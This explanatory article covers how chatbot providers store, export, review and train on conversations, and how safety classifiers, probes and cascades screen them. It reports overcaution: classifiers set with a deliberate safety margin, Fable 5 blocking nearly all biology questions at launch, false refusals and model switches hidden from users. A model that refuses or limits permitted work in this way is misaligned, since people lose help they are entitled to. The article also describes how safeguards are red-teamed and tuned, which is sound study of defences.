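# How AI companies process chatbot conversations: safety screening, summaries, quality scores and training data

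## What happens to a conversation after it is sent

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Three of the best known, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run in data centres controlled by their providers (the companies that operate them, respectively OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), not on the user's phone or laptop. Each message must reach a data centre before the chatbot can answer it, and the provider usually keeps a copy. This stored text, with any files that belong to it, is commonly called a transcript or conversation log.

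Chatbot providers run software over conversation transcripts to look for signs of harm, write titles and summaries, and estimate how well the chatbot did. Employees and contractors read a portion of the transcripts. Providers also use some transcripts to train later models.

Every chatbot service uses a language model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Before training, a model fills the gap more or less at random. During training, it processes huge quantities of text while software makes small adjustments to the weights, until "right", "around" and "back" become likely endings. The finished model writes its answers the same way, one token (a word or piece of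 a word) at a time, with some randomness in the choice.

A conversation changes a model's weights only if the provider later includes it in training. A chatbot can still seem to remember last month's chat because software retrieves saved notes or old messages and adds them to the model's input along with the new message.

### From the phone to the server and back

Suppose someone types "My landlord has kept my deposit. Help me write a letter" into a chatbot app and attaches a photo of the lease.

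The app sends both over an encrypted connection. Anthropic, for example, encrypts users' data in transit and in storage. This stops an eavesdropper on the network, or a thief with a stolen disk, from reading it. The provider can still read it, because its systems need the readable text to answer. In end-to-end encrypted messaging, by contrast, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. The provider also receives technical details with the message. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the device's internet address, the type of browser and its settings, and the date and time of the request.

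On the server, software assembles the model's input, and the tenant's sentence is often a small part of it. The provider adds its own instructions on how the chatbot should behave, the earlier messages in the chat, and possibly saved memories or the user's standing instructions. The API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model, has a similar arrangement. In OpenAI's developer reference page *Create a conversation*, each message has content and a role, and instructions in the "system" or "developer" role take precedence.

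Attachments need interpreting too. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes using Google Lens, an image-recognition tool, to identify what a picture shows and read any text in it. So in Gemini, the names, address and rent on the lease would become part of the model's input.

The model now writes its reply. Large providers run other models alongside it, called safety classifiers, that label or score text for signs of a defined kind of harm. For example, a classifier may estimate how likely a message is to be about self-harm. If the answer requires a web search, the provider may send part of the request to another company. OpenAI warns that its search and shopping partners' own terms and privacy policies apply to any data they receive.

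*Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users* (Zhang, 2026) describes one of the main databases behind ChatGPT. A single primary server accepts every change, and nearly 50 copies in several regions of the world handle most of the reading. OpenAI has been moving data that changes often to other systems, which spread it over many servers. Zhang, an OpenAI engineer, does not specify which of these systems holds the text of chats. OpenAI tells users only that their content is stored on its own systems and those of service providers, "in the US and around the world".

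### What the record contains

The easiest way to see what a provider keeps is to request a copy. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* explains how users with personal accounts can download their data as a ZIP archive, which may take up to seven days to arrive. An independent developer who wrote a program to convert these archives has documented their contents in *ChatGPT Export Format* and *Data Models*. Each conversation has an identifier, a title, start and last-change times, a model name and the messages. The archive also includes uploaded files and generated images. Separate files contain the account's email address, phone number and birth year, its settings (including whether the user allows training), and each thumbs-up or thumbs-down, with its time and the related conversation.

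The messages form a branching structure. When a user edits a sent message, ChatGPT starts a new branch and keeps the earlier wording in the record, off the main path. If the tenant had sent the landlord's full name and then edited it out, the record would still contain it.

Google lists more types of data for Gemini, which connects to phones and other Google products. The list includes the steps the model took to reach an answer, summaries of chats, and crash reports. Depending on the features in use, it also includes page content from the Chrome browser, contacts, call and message logs, and the apps on the phone. Google broadens a user's location to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users before saving it with a chat.

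A download is good evidence that a provider holds the data in it, but the provider may also hold data that the download leaves out. The developer's inventory of ChatGPT files lists neither classification scores, the numbers or labels that safety classifiers attach to conversations, nor quality scores, which estimate how well the chatbot served the user. OpenAI may still have both. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that four Canadian privacy regulators found that the export tool did not always provide all the personal information OpenAI holds about a user. The company promised them a more readable format, and current archives include a viewer that opens in a browser, but the regulators had objected to missing information as well as poor readability.

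### Keeping, processing, reading and training

Talk about chatbot privacy tends to run four questions together. Does the provider keep the conversation? Does software process it? Can a person read it? Does it go into the training of a model? A "no" to the last leaves the other three open, as Gemini's temporary chats show. Google offers these for conversations that users do not want in their history, and handles them differently from chats under the ordinary "Keep activity" setting:

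| | Chat with "Keep activity" on | Temporary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Does Google keep it? | Yes, for 18 months unless the user chooses otherwise | Yes, for 72 hours |
| Does software process it? | Yes, to answer, to protect users and Google, and to improve services | Yes, to answer and to protect users and Google |
| Can a person read it? | Yes, for safety and to improve services | Yes, for safety |
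| Does it train Google's models? | Yes | No |

Google does not train its models on temporary chats, but it keeps them for three days, runs software over them and may show them to a reviewer.

OpenAI says authorised staff or service providers may open a user's content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason.

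Whether a company trains on a conversation can depend on what the training is for. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company does not use incognito chats, its version of the temporary chat, to improve Claude, but it reserves the right to use conversations that its classifiers flag (mark as passing a threshold for action or review) to improve its internal safety models.

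When companies train models on chats, they usually do it through fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on selected examples or ratings. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada describes this process for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the office's inquiry began. OpenAI first trained them on the general patterns of language, using a vast body of text, more than 99% of it from publicly accessible internet sources. It then fine-tuned them on a subset of users' chats and on material from human trainers.

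Providers say they take steps to de-identify chats before this happens, by removing names and other details that could show who wrote them. De-identifying can mean two different things. A provider can cut the link between the text and the account, as Google does before it sends chats to outside reviewers, but this leaves the tenant's letter intact, including the address and signature. A provider can also use software to search the text for identifying details and mask them, which protects only the details the software finds. Anthropic does both. It separates chats from the user ID before any review, and its *Updates to our consumer terms* describes automated tools that "filter or obfuscate sensitive data".

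OpenAI also combined the two for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using another company's filtering tool. The Canadian regulators accepted that this reduced the risk, but three of the four offices concluded that it did not ensure that sensitive personal information stayed out of training. OpenAI disputed most of the findings and has since replaced the tool with its own.

### During the chat and afterwards

Some processing has to happen during the conversation. Safety classifiers can score messages and replies so that the provider can block a reply before the user sees it. A flag may also lead to human review or the loss of the account later. Software gives the conversation a title soon after it starts. In an A/B test, users chat with randomly assigned versions of the chatbot, and the provider compares the results afterward.

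Other work uses stored text, sometimes months old. Investigators look for misuse that becomes visible only across many conversations or accounts. Memory features condense past chats into notes for future ones. Analysts study what people use chatbots for, using methods that group and summarise conversations so that nobody has to read them one by one. Model judges, which are language models instructed to grade another model's work, can produce quality scores. The provider also selects some transcripts for fine-tuning.

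In explaining its legal grounds under European law, Google lists several purposes for processing conversations, including updating safety classifiers, measuring how people use Gemini, and learning which model should answer which kind of question. Deleting a chat immediately may keep it out of later processing, but any screening that ran during the conversation will already have happened.

### Consumer and business services

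The rules for handling a conversation depend more on the account than on the model. A consumer service is a chatbot that someone uses through a personal account, free or paid. A business service is a model that people use under a company contract, through a workplace account or the API. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists Claude Free, Pro and Max as consumer plans, while Claude Team, Claude Enterprise and the developer platform come under commercial terms. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can come under either set of terms, and the consumer terms apply when the user signs in with a consumer account.

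Personal and business accounts differ most visibly in whether their chats are used for training. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. By default it does not use content from the API or from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, though organisations can choose to share theirs where OpenAI offers that option. Business customers' contracts, rather than OpenAI's privacy policy, govern the content it processes for them. These contracts may include zero data retention, which means that the provider does not keep prompts and answers after processing, with stated exceptions.

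For an employee, a business account may well be less private than a personal one. The administrators of a ChatGPT business account can access its members' content, so if a tenant used a work account to write to the landlord, their employer might read it. Members of Business, Enterprise and Healthcare workspaces also can't download their own records and have to ask the workspace owner for them. University users may be able to download theirs, since OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace* describes a download limited to the member's own data.

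### What the evidence can show

Outsiders cannot inspect a provider's servers, so most public knowledge of these practices comes from the companies' own policies and help pages. A policy describes what a company allows itself to do. If it says the company "may" use chats for some purpose, the company may do so constantly, rarely or not at all. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can require businesses to follow their privacy notices. A policy is therefore better evidence of the limits of a practice than of how often it happens.

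*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of six large American developers as of May 2025. Based on these documents alone, all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. The paper also found that the policies often lacked essential information.

The rules are also scattered across many documents. *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), a summary of the study from Stanford HAI, where King works, counts 28 for the six companies. Users who read only one page can get the wrong answer about who can see their chats. On one help page, Anthropic lists two circumstances in which employees can see a consumer's chats: the user has shared them as feedback, or staff need to enforce the usage policy. On another, Anthropic also mentions that a small number of people involved in model training have access to chats from users who allow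 them to be used to improve Claude.

Descriptions of the same policy can also differ. Anthropic describes its September 2025 change as training on chats "if you choose to allow us to", while Stanford HAI describes it as training by default unless the user opts out. Policies also change over time. OpenAI revised its May 2026 policy in September, but *Privacy Policy* (2026), a third-party comparison of the versions, shows that OpenAI kept the description of log data.

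Technical papers and engineering posts explain how a system works, often with measurements, which policies almost never do. But they describe the system as it was on one date, and the company decides what to publish. For example, Zhang wrote about an OpenAI database in January 2026, while the company was still moving part of it elsewhere.

Regulators can ask questions that a company would not otherwise answer in public, but they work slowly and depend a good deal on the company's answers. The Canadian offices relied in particular on written statements from OpenAI's lawyers and interviews with its employees. They published their findings in May 2026, after OpenAI had retired both models they were investigating.

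Court records can contain sworn testimony and internal documents, which the opposing side has a reason to challenge. However, they cover only what the dispute requires, and the accusations in a complaint are not court findings. Leaked documents can describe daily practice in more detail, such as the exact instructions contractors follow when they rate a chat. But a leak shows one project at one time, usually through whatever papers one person could copy. It cannot establish how many conversations went through the same process or whether the provider still uses it.

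## How safety classifiers screen conversations

Safety classifiers score messages and replies during a conversation, and the provider's software acts when a score passes a threshold. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once, each built to detect a specific type of harm, and reports that they must process trillions of tokens.

### From text to score to action

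Suppose a tenant writes, "I could kill my landlord. Help me word this letter." A classifier for violent threats takes in the message, usually with the earlier conversation, and returns a score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.2 and the provider has set the threshold at 0.8, the software doesn't flag the message and the chatbot helps with the letter. If the threshold is 0.1, the software flags the message, although almost any human reader would recognise a figure of speech.

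Classifiers examine more than the text a user types. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for the company's most capable public models, says the checks also cover memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) also lists images and audio.

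Engineers choose a threshold by running the classifier on labelled examples. A low threshold produces more false positives (harmless text that the classifier flags), and a high one produces more false negatives (harmful text that it misses). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses thresholds that minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates, with more weight on false positives. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) starts from an acceptable refusal rate, and for most tests it sets thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

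Screening can be stricter for some users than for others. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes more sensitive screening for people who repeatedly break the rules. The company removes it after a period with few or no violations. OpenAI's Astra model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes exemptions from certain classifier actions that the company offers to vetted organisations, for example for scientific work that overlaps with dangerous subjects.

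### Four ways to build the check

The simplest design is an ordinary language model with written instructions. Software adds the conversation to a prompt that describes the harm, the model generates a verdict on whether the conversation fits the description, and the software extracts that verdict. There may be no score or threshold. Kramár and colleagues tested three Gemini 2.5 models this way on requests for help with cyberattacks. Large models work fairly well on unfamiliar kinds of text, but they are expensive to run. If the checking model is as capable as the chatbot, screening every conversation could double the computing cost.

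A provider can instead fine-tune a model for this one job. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the chatbot may help with. For example, the chatbot should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic explains that the rules sort uses into three groups: prohibited, possibly acceptable but close to dangerous uses, and clearly acceptable. The company generates artificial prompts and answers for each group and trains the classifier on them. If the rules are too broad, it can rewrite them, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

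A probe uses the chatbot's own internal activity. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every token. It needs them to choose the next token and normally discards them afterwards. The simplest probe, a linear probe, turns them into a score with one formula:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts its input to a number between 0 and 1. That number, p, is the score at that token.

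A probe needs very little extra computation because it reuses work the chatbot has already done. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of the smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. The researchers average the scores of neighbouring tokens so that a single odd token doesn't flag a whole chat.

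Probes used to be less accurate than language models, but recent results have narrowed or reversed the gap. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones until the researchers changed how the probes combine scores from different parts of a text. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI trained a probe on more than a million labelled passages. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while a separate language model detected 72.7%. The researchers had set the threshold to flag at most 5% of deliberately difficult harmless examples, so these figures can be used to compare the two methods but not to predict how often either would flag ordinary chats.

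Large providers combine these designs in a cascade, where a check that needs little computation screens every conversation and a more demanding one examines only those the first picks out. Kramár and colleagues' software lets a conversation through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends it to a language model if the score falls in between. Using the language model in about 8% of cases produced fewer errors than either check alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. One version of the cascade outperformed the language model at about a fiftieth of the running cost. Google has used these findings to put probes into the public versions of Gemini.

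OpenAI's screening cascade first checks the subject of the conversation. For biology, Cunningham and colleagues note that a fast classifier determines only whether the content relates to biology. If it does, a second check follows that uses more computation. A student's biology homework would therefore go to the second stage. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempts to obtain harmful help, so it should send less homework to the next stage.

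### During the answer and after it

Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still writing it, so a check that ran only on the finished answer would come too late. Anthropic's live classifiers assess the prompt first, then score the answer in batches of tokens as the model produces it. If the score passes the threshold before the answer is complete, the answer stops there.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor activations in two of the three GPT-5.6 models and can stop an unsafe answer during generation. According to a summary of the card by NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, no new words appear while a second check decides whether to block the answer or let it continue. OpenAI extended the GPT-5.6 safeguards to the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's former default, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*.

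Slower checks run later, and only on text the provider has kept. Anthropic reports that its offline monitors perform better than its live ones because they have more time and computing power, but they cannot intervene straight away. The company uses them to measure how often the live classifiers miss something or flag a harmless chat, and engineers use the results to improve those classifiers.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

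Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for one live system. It covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the system's refusal rate excludes what other classifiers block.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the original version, which used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% but required 23.7% more computation. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations.

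Cunningham and colleagues began the redesign by merging the two classifiers. Their "exchange classifier" examines the answer together with the prompt, because an answer can look harmless alone but harmful next to the question. This more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but required 50% more computation. The researchers then added a model about a third of the size to screen everything first and pass about 10% of traffic to the exchange classifier. Together with other engineering improvements, this reduced computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone.

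The smaller model still had to process every conversation, and it accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost. In the final version, the researchers replaced it with a linear probe. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, also examines the exchange. Software then combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

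| Version | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic tested the final version in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, a larger model.

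The company describes the change in refusals as an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but this overstates the improvement. When the researchers rebuilt the 2025 system, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so the new design reduced refusals by about a third in a direct comparison. The two intermediate versions refused even less traffic than the final one. The reduction in computation is much larger than the reduction in refusals, including in the direct comparison.

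Anthropic also gives 0.05% as the refusal rate for harmless queries in its announcement, but the paper defines the figure as the share of all queries refused, which would include any correct refusals.

Testers spent over 1,700 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the final version. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that worked on all eight test questions.

### Steering, blocking and switching models

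If a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malicious software, Anthropic can automatically extend the system prompt, which contains its instructions to the model. The model still replies, but the added instructions steer what it writes. In a narrow set of cases, the company stops the model from responding at all.

The provider can also pass the request to a model with less dangerous abilities. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Classifiers check every request for offensive cybersecurity, a large part of advanced biology, and a few tasks in the development of leading language models. If a classifier triggers, a model from the less capable Opus series answers instead. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation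 pauses instead. When a user tries to extract the model's private reasoning, no other model answers in its place.

When a prompt triggers GPT-5.6's safeguards in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user can choose to retry it on a less capable model.

Users have objected when a provider switches models without telling them. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router (software that chooses which model answers) for sensitive and emotional topics. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one user's complaint about "silent overrides" and notes that users could not turn the feature off. In a statement reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that each switch was temporary and applied to a single message. He also said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, though users who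 did not think to ask might never know about the switch.

Anthropic had a similar dispute in June 2026 over Fable 5's safeguards for language-model development, which users could not see at launch. The company then made them visible. In a statement on Willison's blog, it said hidden safeguards could be narrower and quicker to release, with very few false positives, but called the decision to hide them "the wrong tradeoff".

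### Signs of distress

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI announced that its router would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. By October 2025, OpenAI was sending many of these conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead, to give users a helpful reply sooner.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common these conversations are:

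| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Even 0.15% of ChatGPT's users would be about 1.2 million people a week, going by the 800 million users in the title of Zhang's database post. OpenAI warns that its percentages are initial estimates and may change materially as its methods improve. Experts' clinical judgments also vary; when they rated ChatGPT's responses to such conversations, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

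A message that looks ordinary on its own can be worrying in light of earlier messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a May 2026 update in which OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a chat. In rare, high-risk cases, ChatGPT can also use short safety summaries of previous chats. OpenAI keeps these summaries for a limited time. In long test conversations, the update improved the rate of safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI designed these tests around difficult cases. They measure how the chatbot replies, not how many people in distress the system misses in everyday use.

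OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests with "safety context", a safeguard that combines signals from different conversations. OpenAI was still developing this approach in September 2026.

### Age prediction

ChatGPT also estimates whether a user is under 18. The estimate applies to the whole account, so its effects last longer than those of a flag on one message. OpenAI announced the rollout for consumer plans in *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026), and the feature remains in use.

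OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals used to predict a user's age, including the general topics they talk about, how and at what times of day they use ChatGPT, and how long the account has existed. A prediction can outweigh the date of birth given at sign-up. It can also change, so an adult's account may move to ChatGPT for Teens after a period in the adult version. The teen version reduces content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, and discussion of extreme dieting.

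In October 2025, OpenAI was still developing its age-detection system and planned to use the under-18 version of ChatGPT whenever it was unsure of someone's age. This approach protects more teenagers but misclassifies more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults were placed in the teen version and had to provide more personal information to leave it.

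An adult whom OpenAI's age prediction system mistakes for a minor can correct the error through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, an identity document or both. Persona deletes these within seven days of verification. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the images, and stops running age prediction on the account. OpenAI acknowledges that the system is "not perfect" but gives no error rate on its help page, so outsiders cannot tell how many adults it misclassifies.

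### Rare harms and false flags

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false flags when it screens for something rare. OpenAI compares this to testing for an illness that affects one person in 10,000, where a highly accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

If 100 of one million conversations are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will find 95 of the harmful conversations and miss five. It will also flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. Of its roughly 1,095 flags, 95, or about 9%, will be correct.

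The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the harm is. If 10,000 of the million conversations were harmful, the same classifier would produce 9,500 correct flags and 990 false ones, so about 91% of its flags would be correct.

A second check can remove most of the false flags. Suppose it examines the 1,095 flagged conversations, confirms 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the others. About 90 correct flags and 50 false ones remain, so 64% of the remaining flags are correct. But the system now misses ten harmful conversations instead of five.

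The provider can recover some of these by making the first check less strict about what it passes on. Suppose the first check now catches 99 of the 100 harmful conversations but also picks out 5% of the harmless ones, about 50,000. If the second check confirms 95% of the harmful conversations and only 0.1% of the harmless ones, it leaves 94 correct flags and 50 false ones:

| Design | Conversations the second check examines | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Harmful conversations missed |
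|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | None | 95 | 1,000 | 9% | 5 |
| Strict first check, then a second | 1,095 | 90 | 50 | 64% | 10 |
| Loose first check, then a second | About 50,100 | 94 | 50 | 65% | 6 |

The last row resembles Anthropic's system, in which the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. In these examples, the two checks make mistakes independently. In practice, both classifiers may misread the same figure of speech, so the second removes fewer of the first's false flags. This is one reason to pair a probe with an ordinary classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and an ordinary classifier agreed less closely than the scores of two ordinary classifiers.

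The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05%, or 500 refusals per million queries. If only 100 of those million queries were harmful, at least 400 refusals would be mistakes. Anthropic has not published how common harmful queries are, so the true proportion of mistaken refusals could be higher or lower.

Providers still have a good reason to screen every conversation, because they do not know in advance which 100 are harmful, and checking a random 1% would find about one of them. Screening the rest with probes takes little computing power. At least for weapons, one missed request could also do far more damage than many unnecessary refusals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore includes a "safety margin" by deliberately setting classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless.

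A classifier's safety margin can be wide enough to block many harmless questions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. Two months later, a retrained classifier reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Researchers in virology or drug design still could not rely on Fable 5 for professional work. In cybersecurity, companies blocked more that summer. A new Fable 5 classifier flagged more routine coding and debugging, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models.

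False flags can also cost users money. Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology and language-model classifiers block before Fable writes anything. It limits these charges to the categories with the fewest false flags and describes them as a way to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

The acceptable number of false flags depends on what the provider does with flagged conversations. Moving a harmless question to a slightly weaker model is a nuisance, but human review is more intrusive. If an employee opened every flagged conversation in the single-check example, about 1,000 of the 1,095 would be harmless.

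## What follows when a conversation is flagged

Suppose a classifier flags a tenant's message, "I could kill my landlord. Help me word this letter." The provider's software may respond immediately, for example by blocking the answer or switching models, and may also queue the conversation for human review. A reviewer who reads the rest of the chat will find a dispute over a deposit and can dismiss the flag. If the tenant had also asked when the landlord leaves for work and how to buy a gun, the reviewer could ban the account and pass the case to colleagues who decide whether to call the police.

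### Who reads flagged conversations

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations. They look at the conversation around the flagged exchange and the user's behaviour over time, as well as the exchange itself. OpenAI says reviewers work in secure systems, have limited access to user information and must follow confidentiality rules. It does not say how many reviewers there are or whether they are employees or contractors.

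The reviewer may dismiss the flag, give it low priority, act on a violation or escalate the case. A limited number of cases get a deeper investigation of possible real-world harm. In these investigations, staff rate the risk against structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts about difficult cases. The contractors who rate ordinary answers for training do a different job.

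According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), trained experts on the responsible teams review suspected child abuse material only after a classifier has flagged it, and no one else has access to it.

Anthropic has published less about its reviewers. In its 2025 description of its safeguards, Anthropic mentions human review but not who does it or how much of a conversation they see.

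Users can also report harmful answers, but they may not hear back. In September 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, talked to ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders, and reported harmful answers through OpenAI's web form. CCDH describes the test in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

### Warnings, bans and appeals

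A provider that finds a violation can respond without closing the account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists milder measures, such as warning users, limiting their access or stopping them from sharing particular content. The choice depends on the law, how serious the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before. For the most serious violations, OpenAI also tries to close the person's other accounts and detect new ones.

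OpenAI says it "may" notify users of a decision and its reasons, so some may get no explanation. Users can appeal by email or through customer support. Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, users in the European Union have further rights, including a formal complaint process and out-of-court dispute settlement.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts worldwide from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and granted 42,000, according to its Transparency Hub (2026). In the same months of 2025, it banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals (Anthropic, 2025).

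Bans rose more than sixteenfold in a year, but dangerous conversations may not have risen as much. The 2026 total also includes bans for breaking the terms of service or using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it, while the 2025 page mentions only violations of the usage policy. Anthropic also blocks fraudulent accounts, which one person can create in large numbers. It does not break the total down by reason.

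The appeal figures give a rough idea of how many bans were mistakes. Users appealed about 3.5% of the 11.4 million bans, and Anthropic reversed about 11% of those, or about 42,000. If the other bans were wrong equally often, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. The true number is probably much lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal and the operators of fake accounts have little reason to. But it may well be higher than 42,000, since some wrongly banned people will have given up or opened another account.

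OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* has no comparable worldwide totals. The company publishes EU counts in separate spreadsheets, but it is hard to tell from them how many people were banned. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI categorizes warnings as suspensions and counts each action separately, even when several concern the same piece of content.

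### Child sexual abuse material

US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, which the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. Large providers also search for this material, although the law does not require it. NCMEC reviews each report and sends it to the appropriate police force. In its account of reporting in early 2025, OpenAI says a report may include the material itself and information about the user and the child. The company sends supplementary reports in the worst cases, such as ongoing abuse.

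Providers detect the material mainly through hash matching and classifiers. In hash matching, software computes a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image and compares it with those of images that experts have confirmed as abuse. This works only for known images, so providers use classifiers to estimate whether a new image shows abuse. Of the 15,079 reports Anthropic sent in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar dangers to a child.

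Chatbots have also created new forms of abuse for providers to look for. Some users upload abuse images and ask for detailed descriptions of them, or include them in sexual roleplay. In 2025, OpenAI said it reported every upload of abuse material and every request for it, and immediately banned the account responsible. If the user was on another company's app built on OpenAI's models, OpenAI told the developer, who could then ban the user. It banned developers who failed to fix a persistent problem.

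OpenAI made 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 a year earlier. More reports do not necessarily mean more abuse. The WIRED article *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* notes that a company may have improved its detection or changed its reporting criteria. Several reports can also concern the same image.

Many reports are of little use to investigators. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some connection to generative AI, out of 21.3 million in all:

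| What the AI-related reports concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Submissions from Amazon AI Services with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without text prompts | More than 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell how the user had used it | More than 133,000 |
| Attempts to generate abuse images from uploaded images and text prompts | More than 30,000 |
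| Abuse material in AI training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming through chat | 3,000 |

### OpenAI's November 2026 tools

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026, announced a new image classifier, warnings in ChatGPT and tools for police. OpenAI developed the classifier with help from NCMEC, and approved organisations can use it for free. It gives a separate signal when an image may be AI-generated.

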